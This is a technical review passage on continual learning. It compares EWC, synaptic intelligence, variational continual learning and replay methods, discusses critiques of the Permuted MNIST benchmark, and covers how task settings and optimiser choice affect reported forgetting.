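Here Δₖ is the distance between the weight's starting and final values, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. While the network learns the next task, the penalty on each weight is cΩₖ times the square of its distance from its old value, where c has the same role as λ. Suppose a weight moved by 0.5 and lowered the loss by 0.1. Ignoring ξ, its importance is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. With c = 1, moving it all the way back would add a penalty of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which equals the reduction in loss from the original move. The method adds up importances from successive tasks and needs no separate pass through the data after each one.

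Zenke and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units on ten permutations, for 20 passes each. The network did slightly worse than the same network trained on all ten at once, and about as well as EWC. Swaroop and colleagues list this result, too, as 97 per cent.

Zenke and colleagues also compared the importances ωₖ from different tasks. In the first layer they were uncorrelated, with or without the penalty, as expected, since each task shuffles the pixels differently. In the second layer they became increasingly correlated without the penalty, which Zenke and colleagues identify as the likely cause of forgetting. The penalty kept them largely uncorrelated, so the network was learning new tasks with different weights.

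This seems to conflict with the EWC experiment, in which tasks shared weights in the later layers, but the two methods measure importance differently. A weight that stays at its old value contributes nothing to the fall in the new task's loss, so its ωₖ is zero even if the new task relies on it, while its Fisher importance can still be high. The networks also differed greatly in width, and layers of 2,000 units leave more room for separate solutions.

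Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, showed that synaptic intelligence works for a different reason from the one its inventors gave. Training estimates the slope from a small batch of images, so each estimate contains noise. Synaptic intelligence multiplies each estimate by the step it determined and adds up the products, which squares the noise. Squared noise is never negative, so it accumulates instead of cancelling out. In Benzing's measurements, this unintended part of the sum was five to six times as large as the intended part.

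Benzing then tested the two parts separately on ten permutations, in a set-up close to the original. Full synaptic intelligence averaged 97.2 per cent, as did a version that used only the accidental part. A version without that part averaged 96.3. EWC reached 97.1 and memory aware synapses reached 97.3. Memory aware synapses rates weights by how strongly they affect the network's output. Benzing attributed the similar scores to how the methods calculate importance, since the importances in synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher value that EWC uses.

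A high score therefore did not show that the theory behind the method was right. Changing the training conditions was a better test of the theory. Benzing predicted that larger batches, which are less noisy, would harm synaptic intelligence in particular. With batches of 2,048 images, its accuracy fell to 96.2 per cent, while a variant that estimates the Fisher value directly stayed at 97.1 per cent.

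### Variational continual learning and the size of the network

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, apply Bayes' rule more fully. They give each weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², and the distributions after one task become the prior for the next. EWC infers the width of its Gaussian from the curvature at one point. Variational continual learning fits the whole distribution by minimising

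average loss over weights drawn from the new distribution + KL(new ‖ old)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. For a single weight, the part of this term that depends on the means is (μ_new − μ_old)² / (2σ²_old). This is the EWC penalty with 1/σ²_old in place of F, so weights that earlier tasks determined precisely are hard to move. The method has no λ to tune.

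In a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units each, variational continual learning averaged 90 per cent accuracy after ten permutations, compared with 86 for synaptic intelligence and 84 for EWC. Its score rose to 93 per cent when it stored 200 images from each task and trained on them just before testing, and to 95.5 per cent when it stored 5,000. Farquhar and Gal attribute the method's success here partly to the small, evenly spread gradients that permuted images produce.

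The comparison was uneven. Nguyen and colleagues tried five penalty strengths for each rival method and kept the best, which favoured the rivals. But they trained the rivals for 20 passes per task and their own method for 100. Training length matters, as later work by Swaroop and colleagues showed. They raised the method's score without stored images from 90 to 93 per cent, mainly by training for 800 passes per task. That gain is half as large as the method's original lead over EWC.

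Network size matters even more, as the averages that Swaroop and colleagues collected for ten permutations show:

| Method | Two layers of 100 units | Two layers of 2,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 84% | 97% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86% | 97% |
| Variational continual learning (2017) | 90% | – |
| Variational continual learning (2019) | 93% | – |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation | 96% | – |

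The last method follows the same reasoning as EWC but keeps some of the interactions between weights that EWC ignores. On a small network of about 90,000 weights it scored 12 points more than EWC, which suggests that EWC's approximation lowers its score substantially. On a large network of about 5.6 million weights EWC already reaches 97 per cent, so a better approximation has little room to improve the score. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that the benchmark "primarily tests for model capacity", and recommend layers of 100 or 256 units and at least ten tasks.

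A simple case explains why capacity matters so much. Nguyen and colleagues, repeating a calculation from the EWC paper, consider a linear model with D weights that learns one random pattern per task. With EWC's penalty, the model stores the t-th pattern at a strength of about

1 / (1 + t/D)

With 1,000 weights, the hundredth pattern is stored at 91 per cent of full strength, the thousandth at 50 per cent and the nine-thousandth at 10 per cent. *NORACL* (2026) concludes that a fixed-size network trained with EWC inevitably stores a smaller share of each new task than of the last. These numbers do not carry over to Permuted MNIST, because classifying digits takes far more than one pattern. But they show how the penalty reduces plasticity to improve retention, and why a wide network can delay the loss of plasticity until after the tenth task.

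Swaroop and colleagues also found that only 11 of the 100 units in their network's second hidden layer were active, and that the weights from these units to the outputs did not change between tasks. They infer that the hidden layers undo each shuffle and pass the result to a fixed classifier. This agrees with the high overlap that Kirkpatrick and colleagues found near the output. But with 11 active units for ten digits, the tasks may share little more than a code for the labels.

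### A replication in 2025

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, repeated the two EWC experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. On three permutations they obtained the same ranking, with EWC ahead of both the uniform penalty and plain training, but their accuracies were lower. They suggest that differences in tuning, architecture or computing power could be responsible, and also raise the possibility of "undisclosed training tricks", for which they give no direct evidence. One known difference is that they added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, because the original paper does not mention whether its networks used it.

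On ten permutations, with ten passes for each, EWC was clearly better than plain training only at retaining the first task. Their overall accuracy was close, and plain training also forgot relatively little.

In their replication, Loke and colleagues also found a problem with the original early-stopping rule, which ends training on a permutation once the error on held-out images from all permutations so far keeps rising. Most tasks received only about two effective passes, because the network was forgetting earlier permutations. The rule protects old tasks by cutting short the training on new ones, and it needs images from old tasks to do so. Accuracies obtained with it reflect this protection as well as EWC's penalty.

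### How accurate the importances need to be

Researchers are still studying how best to estimate a weight's importance. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) analyses how the estimates depend on gradients, focusing on the output layer. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced the Fisher values with a running average of squared gradients that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already maintains. On Permuted MNIST, in a network with 2.1 million weights, the substitute averaged 94.47 per cent, compared with 94.55 for the usual estimate. Both did better than treating all weights as equally important.

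Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, measured more directly how much the estimates contribute. The study began with an idea from biology, that brain cells might exchange signals about what to preserve through thin connecting tubes. Aryal imitated this with temporary links that spread importance between the units of a layer. Links between units that were active together brought no significant gain, but random links helped. They did so because, on average, they pull every estimate towards the mean of its layer:

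new importance = (1 − β) × estimate + β × layer mean

Applying this formula directly, without any links, worked equally well. Aryal used 20 permutations and two hidden layers of 256 units, with one importance estimate for each unit. Average accuracy was 33 per cent without protection and 79.5 per cent with the original estimates. Moving the estimates a quarter of the way to the mean (β = 0.25) raised it to 82.2 per cent. Replacing them with the mean (β = 1), which protects all units in a hidden layer equally, lowered it to 77.9 per cent.

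The individual importance estimates thus added less than two points over equal protection within each hidden layer, and just over four after the adjustment. Most of the 47-point gain over plain training came simply from keeping the network near its old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found a uniform penalty much less effective, but they applied the same penalty to every weight in the network, whereas Aryal's still protected the output layer's units according to their importance.

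Aryal then estimated an importance for every weight, as standard EWC does, and varied the number of images used:

| Images per task used for the estimate | EWC | Change with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.7% | +19.6 points |
| 50 | 75.8% | +6.2 points |
| 200 | 82.2% | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 83.2% | −0.4 points |

When the estimates come from few images, they are noisy and averaging removes much of the noise, but with enough images it removes useful information. The same method can therefore score 62 or 83 per cent depending on a detail of its implementation, so a new method that beats EWC may only have beaten a poor estimate of importance. This is less of a concern for the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, who used 600 images per task.

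For memory aware synapses, the adjustment still added about one point with 1,000 images. Aryal attributes this to a systematic error in that method's importances. But the penalty strength was chosen only once, without the adjustment, so retuning it might remove the difference.

The adjustment did not help on Split CIFAR-100, a different kind of test that divides 100 classes of colour photographs into ten tasks with separate output heads. Setting β = 0.25 lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.3 points, but each comparison used only five runs, and none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. According to Aryal, networks forgot little on this test, so spreading protection more widely mainly made new tasks harder to learn. By contrast, weight-protecting methods fail to prevent severe forgetting on Split MNIST with a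 single output head, despite their high scores on Permuted MNIST.

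## Why unrecognisable images make old tasks easier to keep

Farquhar and Gal, who first presented their critique at a workshop in 2018, argue that weight-protecting methods score higher on Permuted MNIST than on Split MNIST because of how the images look. Their revised paper of 2019 calls Permuted MNIST an "unrealistic best case scenario" for continual learning. Images from a new permutation look nothing like those the network was trained on, so its predictions should be uncertain. In real applications, they argue, new situations usually look similar enough to old ones that a network tends to make confident mistakes. They suspect that these mistakes cause much of the forgetting. If so, a test that avoids them makes weight-protecting methods look better than they are.

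They object to later researchers adopting the shuffle as a general test of continual learning, but not to its first use by Goodfellow and colleagues, who were studying whether networks reuse concepts.

### Five requirements for a fair test

Farquhar and Gal do not propose a single replacement, because the uses of continual learning vary too much. Their examples include a wind-turbine controller that must cope with changing seasons and an advertising system that cannot store all its data. Instead, they list five requirements and ask researchers to state openly which of them a test leaves out. They illustrate the list with a Mars rover that must adapt to new terrain and still be able to drive on the old:

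| Requirement | For the rover | Met by ten-task Permuted MNIST? |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs resemble old ones enough to cause some confident predictions of old classes | New terrain reaches the rover through the same sensors, wired in the same way | No |
| All tasks share one output head | The same outputs drive the motors on all terrain | Yes |
| The network receives no task label at test time | If the rover could always tell rock from dust, it could keep a separate policy for each | Yes |
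| The network cannot retrain freely on old tasks | The rover would have to drive back to the old terrain | Yes |
| There are more than two tasks | The rover may meet any number of terrains | Yes |

They allow exceptions. For example, they consider it reasonable to retrain on old tasks when researchers have a simulator for every task. But they found no weight-protecting method shown to do well on a test that meets all five requirements.

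### How mistakes change the weights

A classifier usually converts its ten output scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and its loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct digit. If y_k is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for every other, the slope of the loss with respect to score k is

slope = p_k − y_k

This is the network's error at output k. Gradient descent lowers the scores with positive errors and raises those with negative ones. The slope for a weight between a hidden unit and output k is this error times the unit's activity, so larger errors change the last layer more.

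If a network sees a shuffled 7 and gives every digit a probability of 0.1, its error is −0.9 at the output for 7 and +0.1 at each of the other nine. Suppose instead that a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 sees an ordinary 7, gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally. Its error is +0.99 at the output for 1, about −1 at the output for 7, and almost nothing elsewhere.

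The absolute errors add up to 1.8 for the unsure network and 2.0 for the confident one. The total is always 2(1 − p), so it can't exceed 2. For a single image, confidence mostly concentrates the error on two outputs and adds little to its size.

The two cases differ much more once gradient descent averages the errors over a batch of images. Suppose a batch of shuffled images contains every digit equally often, and the network gives each digit a probability of 0.1. Each output has an error of −0.9 on the tenth of the images where it is correct and +0.1 on the rest, so its average error is −0.09 + 0.09 = 0. In the other case, the batch contains only the digits 5 to 9, equally often, while the network puts almost all its probability on 0 to 4. The errors no longer cancel, and the average is positive at each old output and negative at each new one. If the network spreads its guesses evenly over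 the old digits, these averages are about +0.2 and −0.2, and their absolute values add up to about 2.0 across the ten outputs.

The cancellation is complete only for the constants added to the scores, which affect every image equally. A hidden unit's activity varies from image to image, so the average slope for its weights keeps the part of that variation related to the label, which is what the network needs to learn. Small batches also contain uneven numbers of each digit, so with 16 images per batch and uniform predictions, chance leaves an average total of about 0.6.

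Large average errors matter because EWC's pull on a weight is zero when a new task begins and grows as the weight moves away from its old value. If the pull equals the distance moved, a slope of 0.1 in the new task's loss moves the weight by 0.1 before the two forces balance, while a slope of 1 moves it ten times as far.

Training may eventually bring the weight back, since the data slope shrinks as the network learns. In a simple model with one best solution, large early steps would not change the end result. But a neural network has many solutions, and the route it takes can determine which one it reaches. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022), a doctoral thesis that restates the critique, explains why the route may matter here. The penalty approximates what the old data would require well only near the old weights, and large early steps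 take the network to a region where the approximation is poor. Farquhar and Gal accept that an exact description of the old tasks would not have this problem.

### Entropy and gradients early in the second task

To test their explanation, Farquhar and Gal trained a network on one task with variational continual learning and then observed the start of its training on a second. In the permuted condition, the network learned ordinary MNIST and then a random permutation of it. In the split condition, it learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. After 120 passes through the first task, the network trained on 15 batches of 16 images from the second. They repeated this 100 times per condition, restoring the network after each run and drawing a new permutation each time.

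They measured confidence by entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when the network is certain and highest when it gives all digits equal probability. Early in the second task, average entropy was 0.453 in the permuted condition and 0.003 in the split condition. In the last layer, the gradients from the data were much larger in the split condition, and so was their ratio to the gradients from the penalty. All three measurements are consistent with the explanation.

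But an entropy of 0.453 is well below the maximum for ten digits, which is 2.30 with natural logarithms. A network that gives one digit a probability of 92 per cent and divides the rest equally has an entropy of about 0.45. By the same calculation, an entropy of 0.003 corresponds to about 99.97 per cent. If the figures use logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 3.32 and the network was even more confident. The average may include both confident and unsure predictions, but the network's prediction for a typical shuffled image was probably not close to uniform. Since accuracy on a new permutation starts near 10 per cent, many of the predictions must have been fairly confident mistakes.

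The comparison also changes more than the look of the images. In the permuted condition, all ten labels occur in both tasks. In the split condition, the second task contains only labels that the first never used. The worked example can separate the effects of confidence and labels:

| Second task | Probabilities given to each image | Total error, one image | Total error, batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
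| New permutation | 0.1 for every digit | 1.8 | 0 |
| New permutation | 1 for a wrong digit, with every digit chosen equally often | 2.0 | 0 |
| Digits 5–9 after 0–4 | 0.1 for every digit | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Digits 5–9 after 0–4 | 0.2 for every old digit | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Digits 5–9 after 0–4 | 1 for one old digit | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In these cases the batch average depends on whether the network predicts each label as often as it occurs, and hardly at all on how confident it is. A network that gives the five old digits equal probability produces the same average error as one that is certain. Confident mistakes on shuffled images also cancel if they are spread evenly over the digits, though they would add up if the network classified most of them as one digit, such as 8. A network trained only on 0 to 4 learns never to predict 5 to 9, whatever an image looks like, so the new labels alone could account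 for much of the measured difference in gradients.

### Split MNIST with one output head

Farquhar and Gal recommend single-headed Split MNIST as the simplest test that meets all five requirements. The network learns 0/1, then 2/3 and so on up to 8/9, and at every test it must choose between all ten digits. Farquhar and Gal compared EWC, variational continual learning and generative replay. Generative replay trains a separate model to produce images of old digits and mixes these into later training. They also tried variational continual learning with 40 stored images per task, and a control that used the stored images but did not protect old weights.

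Networks trained with EWC, or with variational continual learning without stored images, could perform only the latest task. Farquhar's thesis describes accuracy falling from about 100 per cent after one task to 50 after two and 33 after three, as expected of a network that can classify only the newest pair of digits. Generative replay averaged 96 per cent after all five tasks. Variational continual learning with stored images also did well, but the control did equally well, so protecting the old weights had contributed nothing.

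The results on ten permutations were almost the reverse. Variational continual learning did well with or without stored images, and generative replay did only marginally better. The control, now with 200 stored images per permutation, did badly. Permuted MNIST is therefore easy for weight protection in particular, and not for every approach.

Generative replay was slower than variational continual learning with stored images, which took 7 minutes. The full version of generative replay needed about 18 minutes of training plus 34 minutes to build the image generators. A shortened version took 10 minutes in all and reached 90 per cent accuracy. None of the settings tried for variational continual learning achieved good accuracy on this test, however long it trained.

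They repeated the comparison on Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the digits with small pictures of clothing. Accuracy was lower but the methods ranked the same, which supports their view that the design of a test matters more than the difficulty of its images. They also dropped some of the requirements one at a time. The weight-protecting methods still did poorly when the networks cycled through the five tasks five times, so a test that allows retraining may still be informative. When the test stopped after two tasks, it missed the gap between generative replay and variational continual learning with stored images, because that gap only appeared later in the sequence.

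### Why a stronger penalty did not help

A stronger penalty should help if the only problem is that large data gradients overwhelm it. Farquhar and Gal multiplied the penalty in variational continual learning by 10, 100 and 1,000 on single-headed Split MNIST, and also tried strengthening it only at the start of each task. None of these changes improved accuracy significantly, so Farquhar and Gal concluded that the penalty must push in the wrong direction as well as being too weak.

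EWC's formula for importance suggests how this could happen. The importance of a weight leading to output k contains the factor p_k(1 − p_k), averaged over the old images. After training on 0 and 1 alone, the network gives 7 a probability near zero for every image, so the weights leading to that output appear unimportant. Later training can raise them with almost no penalty, and the network then labels old images as 7. Multiplying the importance values by 1,000 may still protect these weights too little, and could freeze weights that the new task needs. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, because a network that classifies only its first pair of digits correctly scores 20 per cent, the same as one that classifies only its last pair correctly.

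Another of their experiments points to the labels. They trained networks as before, but at test time considered only the two digits in the image's task, and all the methods succeeded. The networks could still tell a 0 from a 1 after learning eight more digits, so despite their confident mistakes, they had not lost what they learned about the old images. They could no longer choose between digits from different tasks. Replay corrects this directly by putting the old labels back into every stage of training.

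### Whether similar tasks cause more forgetting

A better test of the critique would vary how familiar the new images look while keeping the same labels, as Goldfarb and colleagues did with partly shuffled images. In their wider networks, a full shuffle caused less forgetting than a partial one on both MNIST and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters with 26 classes. This supports the claim that a full permutation is an easy case, though Shan and colleagues did not find the same pattern. Neither group measured how confident the networks were.

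*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) explains why moderately similar tasks might interfere most. Ramasesh and colleagues avoided Permuted MNIST, partly because they were concerned that it favours methods that work only in limited settings, and used the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 instead. Their first results seemed contradictory. A network that had learned to tell two objects apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the next task was another pair of objects than when it was a pair of animals. But when the network first learned two animals and two objects together, then learned two more objects, its performance fell more on the old object classes than on the animal classes.

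They resolve this by looking at the features inside the network. A network that has only ever seen objects has no reason to represent animals differently, so an animal task still uses much the same features, with somewhat different demands. A network that has learned both keeps them apart. Their analysis treats these features as fixed after the first task and lets only the last layer change. For a single training step it gives

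change in an old image's scores ≤ learning rate × feature overlap × output error

The output error is the p − y of Farquhar and Gal's argument. The feature overlap measures how similarly the network represents the old image and the new ones. If the images have no features in common, the old answers stay the same however large the errors are. Nearly identical tasks also cause little forgetting, because the errors are small. Forgetting should therefore be greatest between these extremes. When the images and labels of two tasks were blended in varying proportions, forgetting was greatest at an intermediate blend. Adding an "other" category of unrelated photographs to the first task encouraged the network to represent new images differently and could reduce forgetting.

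A network could therefore easily learn shuffled images without forgetting old ones because the two overlap little, even if it makes confident mistakes on the shuffled images. However, the assumption of fixed features fits photographs better than permutations, because a new pixel order requires the most change in the first layer.

*Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* makes it possible to compare the size of the two factors. It analyses a linear model in which ρₐ is the correlation between the input features of two tasks and ρ_b the correlation between the outputs that go with them. If an untrained model has an error of 1, then

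forgetting = ρₐ² × (1 − 2ρₐρ_b + ρₐ²)

The part in brackets equals the model's error on the new task before it trains on it, so this is again an overlap multiplied by an error:

| Second task | ρₐ | ρ_b | Starting error on it | Forgetting of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same outputs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly new inputs, same outputs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Partly new inputs, unrelated outputs | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
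| Same inputs, unrelated outputs | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A full permutation corresponds to the top row. From the top row to the bottom, the starting error only doubles, while the overlap goes from none to complete. In this model, permutations are therefore harmless mainly because there is no overlap.

An experiment in the same paper confirmed the ranking with a neural network. It replaced the ten labels with numerical codes, so that either the pixels or the codes could change between tasks while all ten digits stayed in use. Retention stayed high when the pixels were shuffled. When the images stayed the same and the codes changed, the network did worse on the first task than an untrained network would. The paper concludes that shuffling images is a "relatively harmless" kind of change and recommends wider benchmarks. But changing the codes is an extreme test, because the same image then requires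 different outputs in different tasks, which does not happen in Split MNIST. No network could get both tasks right without information about which one applies.

In the same analysis, protecting weights with a complete Fisher matrix lets the linear model retain the first task almost perfectly unless the two tasks use nearly the same features. EWC keeps only one importance value per weight, which in theory makes the protection much less reliable, although in the neural network it weakened less than predicted. This fits Farquhar and Gal's suspicion that the direction of the penalty is at fault.

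Other studies define similarity differently and reach different answers. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) varied the similarity of features and outputs separately in small networks and usually found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. In a 2019 study of task sequences, Nguyen and colleagues took their results as support for Farquhar and Gal's conjecture. They arranged five two-class tasks in 120 orders and correlated the final error with the dissimilarity of neighbouring tasks. Four of the eleven correlations were statistically significant, and all four were negative, meaning that error was lower when neighbouring tasks were more dissimilar. But the strongest was −0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. Their networks also had a separate output head for each task, which prevents confusion between old and new labels, so the study could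 not test the proposed mechanism.

*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found the opposite relation. It kept the first task fixed and varied how many of a later task's classes were not in the first. Forgetting increased with the number of unshared classes and decreased when two similar tasks were placed close together in the sequence. These results need not contradict the critique, because "dissimilar" here means different labels, while in Permuted MNIST it means different inputs with the same labels. In this experiment, a later task that shares classes with the first gives the network more practice on them.

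Later work supports the conclusion that a full permutation causes unusually little interference in a large network. It gives weaker support to the claim that low confidence is the reason, because few of these experiments varied confidence separately from feature overlap or the choice of labels. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes research on similarity and forgetting as limited.

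### Removing confident mistakes from language-model training

The most direct evidence that confident mistakes cause forgetting comes from language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such a model trains further on specialised text. They looked for "confident conflicts", tokens for which the model's prediction had low entropy, meaning it was confident, but gave the correct token a low probability. When they left out tokens in the lowest 15 per cent on both measures, forgetting almost disappeared on their benchmarks.

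They then developed a gentler method that multiplies the loss on each token by the entropy of the prediction, scaled between 0 and 1. In a model with 4 billion weights, ordinary training on mathematics raised the average maths score from 68.3 to 69.4 but lowered the score on general tests from 81.1 to 76.5. With entropy weighting, the scores were 69.3 and 80.1. The method also reduced forgetting in models with 9 and 32 billion weights, though the 9-billion model still lost 3.9 points.

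Leaving tokens out may help partly because the model learns less. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, the maths score fell to 65.6, below its starting point. The weighted method is better evidence because it taught the model about as much maths as ordinary training did. The 4-billion-parameter model also forgot more with two rival methods that weight tokens by probability alone, so the combination of confidence and error seems to matter.

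Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to very large gradients. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) also reports that low-probability tokens can produce gradients that overwhelm more useful signals and weaken existing knowledge. But the total error at the outputs is 2(1 − p) here too, so two equally improbable tokens have the same total error whether the model is confident or not. The target of the error probably matters more than its size, because a confident conflict directs the error against a single answer that the model had learned to prefer. These experiments make Farquhar and Gal's mechanism more plausible, but they do not measure how much it contributes to the difference between permuted and split digits.

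### The literal definition of continual learning

Farquhar and Gal concede that Permuted MNIST satisfies "the literal definition of continual learning", but they object that it represents real uses badly. The literal definition does not require the tasks to resemble each other.

It is also hard to say which uses a test should represent. Farquhar's thesis calls the practical value of continual learning "not very clear", although researchers widely assume it. Robots, for instance, rarely receive data in separate sets. Continual learning may be necessary, however, when a privacy law makes an organisation delete its data but lets it keep models trained on them. Whether the new data resemble the deleted data depends on the organisation.

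Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but defend permutations as a starting point for proofs, because the tasks are equally difficult and have an exact mathematical relation to each other. This defence doesn't extend to using permutations to rank methods. Farquhar and Gal note that virtually every method proposed for continual learning had done well on Permuted MNIST, so a good score does little to distinguish them. A bad score can also mislead, since training on stored images alone did badly on permutations but almost perfectly on single-headed Split MNIST. By 2022, researchers often recognised these shortcomings, according to Farquhar's thesis.

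## Task labels, output layers and the scores of ordinary training

Permuted MNIST usually withholds the task label, but researchers also use the name for versions that supply the label and versions in which the network has to infer it. In one set of experiments, EWC averaged 95 per cent accuracy with the label, 94 without it, and 25 when the network had to identify the permutation as well as the digit.

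### One shuffled 7 and three questions

Suppose a network has learned ten permutations, and a researcher tests it on a 7 shuffled by the third. In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task label, "permutation 3", and has to answer "7". In domain-incremental learning, it has to give the same answer without the task label. In class-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the task label either, but has to answer "7 under permutation 3". A 7 under permutation 4 is then a different class, so ten permutations make 100 classes.

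| Setting | The network receives | Correct answer | Outputs | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Image and task label | 7 | 100, in ten heads; the label selects one head of 10 | 10% |
| Domain-incremental | Image | 7 | 10 | 10% |
| Class-incremental | Image | 7 under permutation 3 | 100 | 1% |

*Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) introduced these settings because researchers were using almost as many test protocols as there were new methods. Hsu, Liu and colleagues independently arrived at a similar division in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018). Van de Ven and colleagues point out that any sequence of tasks could in theory be run in all three settings. If x is the image, c the task and y the digit, the network must learn a function from (x, c) to y in the first setting, from x to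 y in the second, and from x to (c, y) in the third.

Permuted MNIST fits domain-incremental learning best, because every task has the same ten answers and only the input changes. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives learning to drive in different weather as a practical example. The class-incremental version is odder, since ten of its 100 classes are the digit 7, each with its pixels in a different order.

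### Ten permutations in every setting

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, ran Permuted MNIST and Split MNIST in all three settings. For the permuted version they added a blank border to make each image 32 by 32 pixels, shuffled all 1,024 pixels, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ten permutations. Each task lasted 5,000 steps of 128 images. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs, in per cent:

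| Method | Permuted, task | Permuted, domain | Permuted, class | Split, task | Split, domain | Split, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
| Learning without forgetting | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generative replay | 92.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
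| Joint training on all tasks | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

These results help to separate two causes that Farquhar and Gal's earlier comparison combined. Their permuted test was domain-incremental, while their single-headed Split MNIST was class-incremental. When both tests are class-incremental, EWC fails on both, with 25 per cent on permutations and 20 on split digits. In the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, the network has to decide whether a digit is the first or second of its pair, that is, whether it is even or odd. EWC averages only 64 per cent on this task, where guessing gives 50, but 94 on domain-incremental permutations. So the setting explains part of the contrast that Farquhar and Gal found, but weight protection still works better on permutations when the setting is the same.

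Permutations also put some methods at a disadvantage, so testing only on them can make a useful method look ineffective. Learning without Forgetting stores no old images. Instead, it records how the old network responds to the new task's images and trains the network to keep giving those responses. It did better than EWC in every setting of Split MNIST, but 12 points worse than plain training on permuted MNIST with task labels. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that images under a new permutation are uncorrelated with the old ones and therefore useless as substitutes for them.

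### Where the label enters the network

Most of the methods used the task label only to choose an output head, although permuted tasks differ at the input. Used this way, the label seems to make little difference, since EWC scored almost the same with and without it. Van de Ven and Tolias therefore tried using the label in the hidden layers, switching off a different random set of hidden units for each permutation. The score for plain training rose from 81.8 to 90.4 per cent, for EWC from 94.7 to 96.9 and for learning without forgetting from 69.8 to 84.2.

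The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* repeats this comparison with five runs per method. Plain training averaged 78.9 per cent without the label, 79.3 with separate output heads and 90.6 when the network used the label to switch off 60 per cent of its hidden units. Separate heads barely helped plain training, which is consistent with the algebra, since a new pixel order requires a change in the first layer but none in the last. A network with a single head can still use the label elsewhere, so "multi-headed" and "task-incremental" are not synonyms.

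A test that supplies task labels needs a stricter baseline than plain training. Van de Ven and colleagues note that one could divide the available weights among several small networks, train one per task and use the label to choose between them. No network forgets its task, because none trains on a second one. On Split MNIST this averaged 99.6 per cent, compared with 99.1 for EWC. They argue that a method for task-incremental learning should have to beat this baseline through transfer between tasks. Their permuted comparison doesn't include it, and permutations offer little to transfer, so a high task-incremental score on Permuted MNIST is weak evidence that a method does more than keep the tasks apart.

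### An ordinary optimiser that equals EWC

Hsu and colleagues asked how much of a continual-learning method's score ordinary training could match. They used ten permutations, with the same padded images and network size as van de Ven and Tolias, and trained for ten passes through each task's data. Besides several continual-learning methods, they tested three ordinary optimisers, an equal penalty on changes to all weights, and simple replay, in which half of every batch is stored images from earlier tasks.

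They also matched the methods' memory. Synaptic intelligence and online EWC, a version of EWC that keeps one running penalty for all old tasks, both store two extra numbers for each weight, or about 4 million in this network. The same space holds about 4,000 images, which is less than 1 per cent of the 600,000 training images in the sequence. Average accuracy over ten runs was as follows, in per cent:

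| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.4 | 74.1 | 14.0 |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 94.7 | 84.6 | 12.8 |
| Adagrad | 94.8 | 92.0 | 29.1 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 95.5 | 91.1 | 13.9 |
| EWC | 95.4 | 91.0 | 26.3 |
| Online EWC | 95.2 | 92.5 | 42.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 96.3 | 93.9 | 58.5 |
| Simple replay | 96.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
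| Joint training on all tasks | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 |

In the usual domain-incremental setting, changing the optimiser from Adam to Adagrad raised accuracy by 18 points. Adagrad dates from 2011 and has nothing to do with forgetting. It adjusts the step for each weight according to the gradients that the weight has had so far:

step = −(learning rate) × g / √(sum of all past g²)

With Adagrad, a weight that had large gradients during earlier tasks takes small steps later, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that this is why Adagrad forgets less. EWC's importance values are also averages of squared gradients, so Adagrad protects weights in a similar way without identifying tasks. Adam instead divides by a running average, in which older gradients fade. A task here lasts about 4,690 steps, so with the usual decay rate of 0.999 per step, less than 1 per cent of the average at the end of a task comes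 from earlier tasks.

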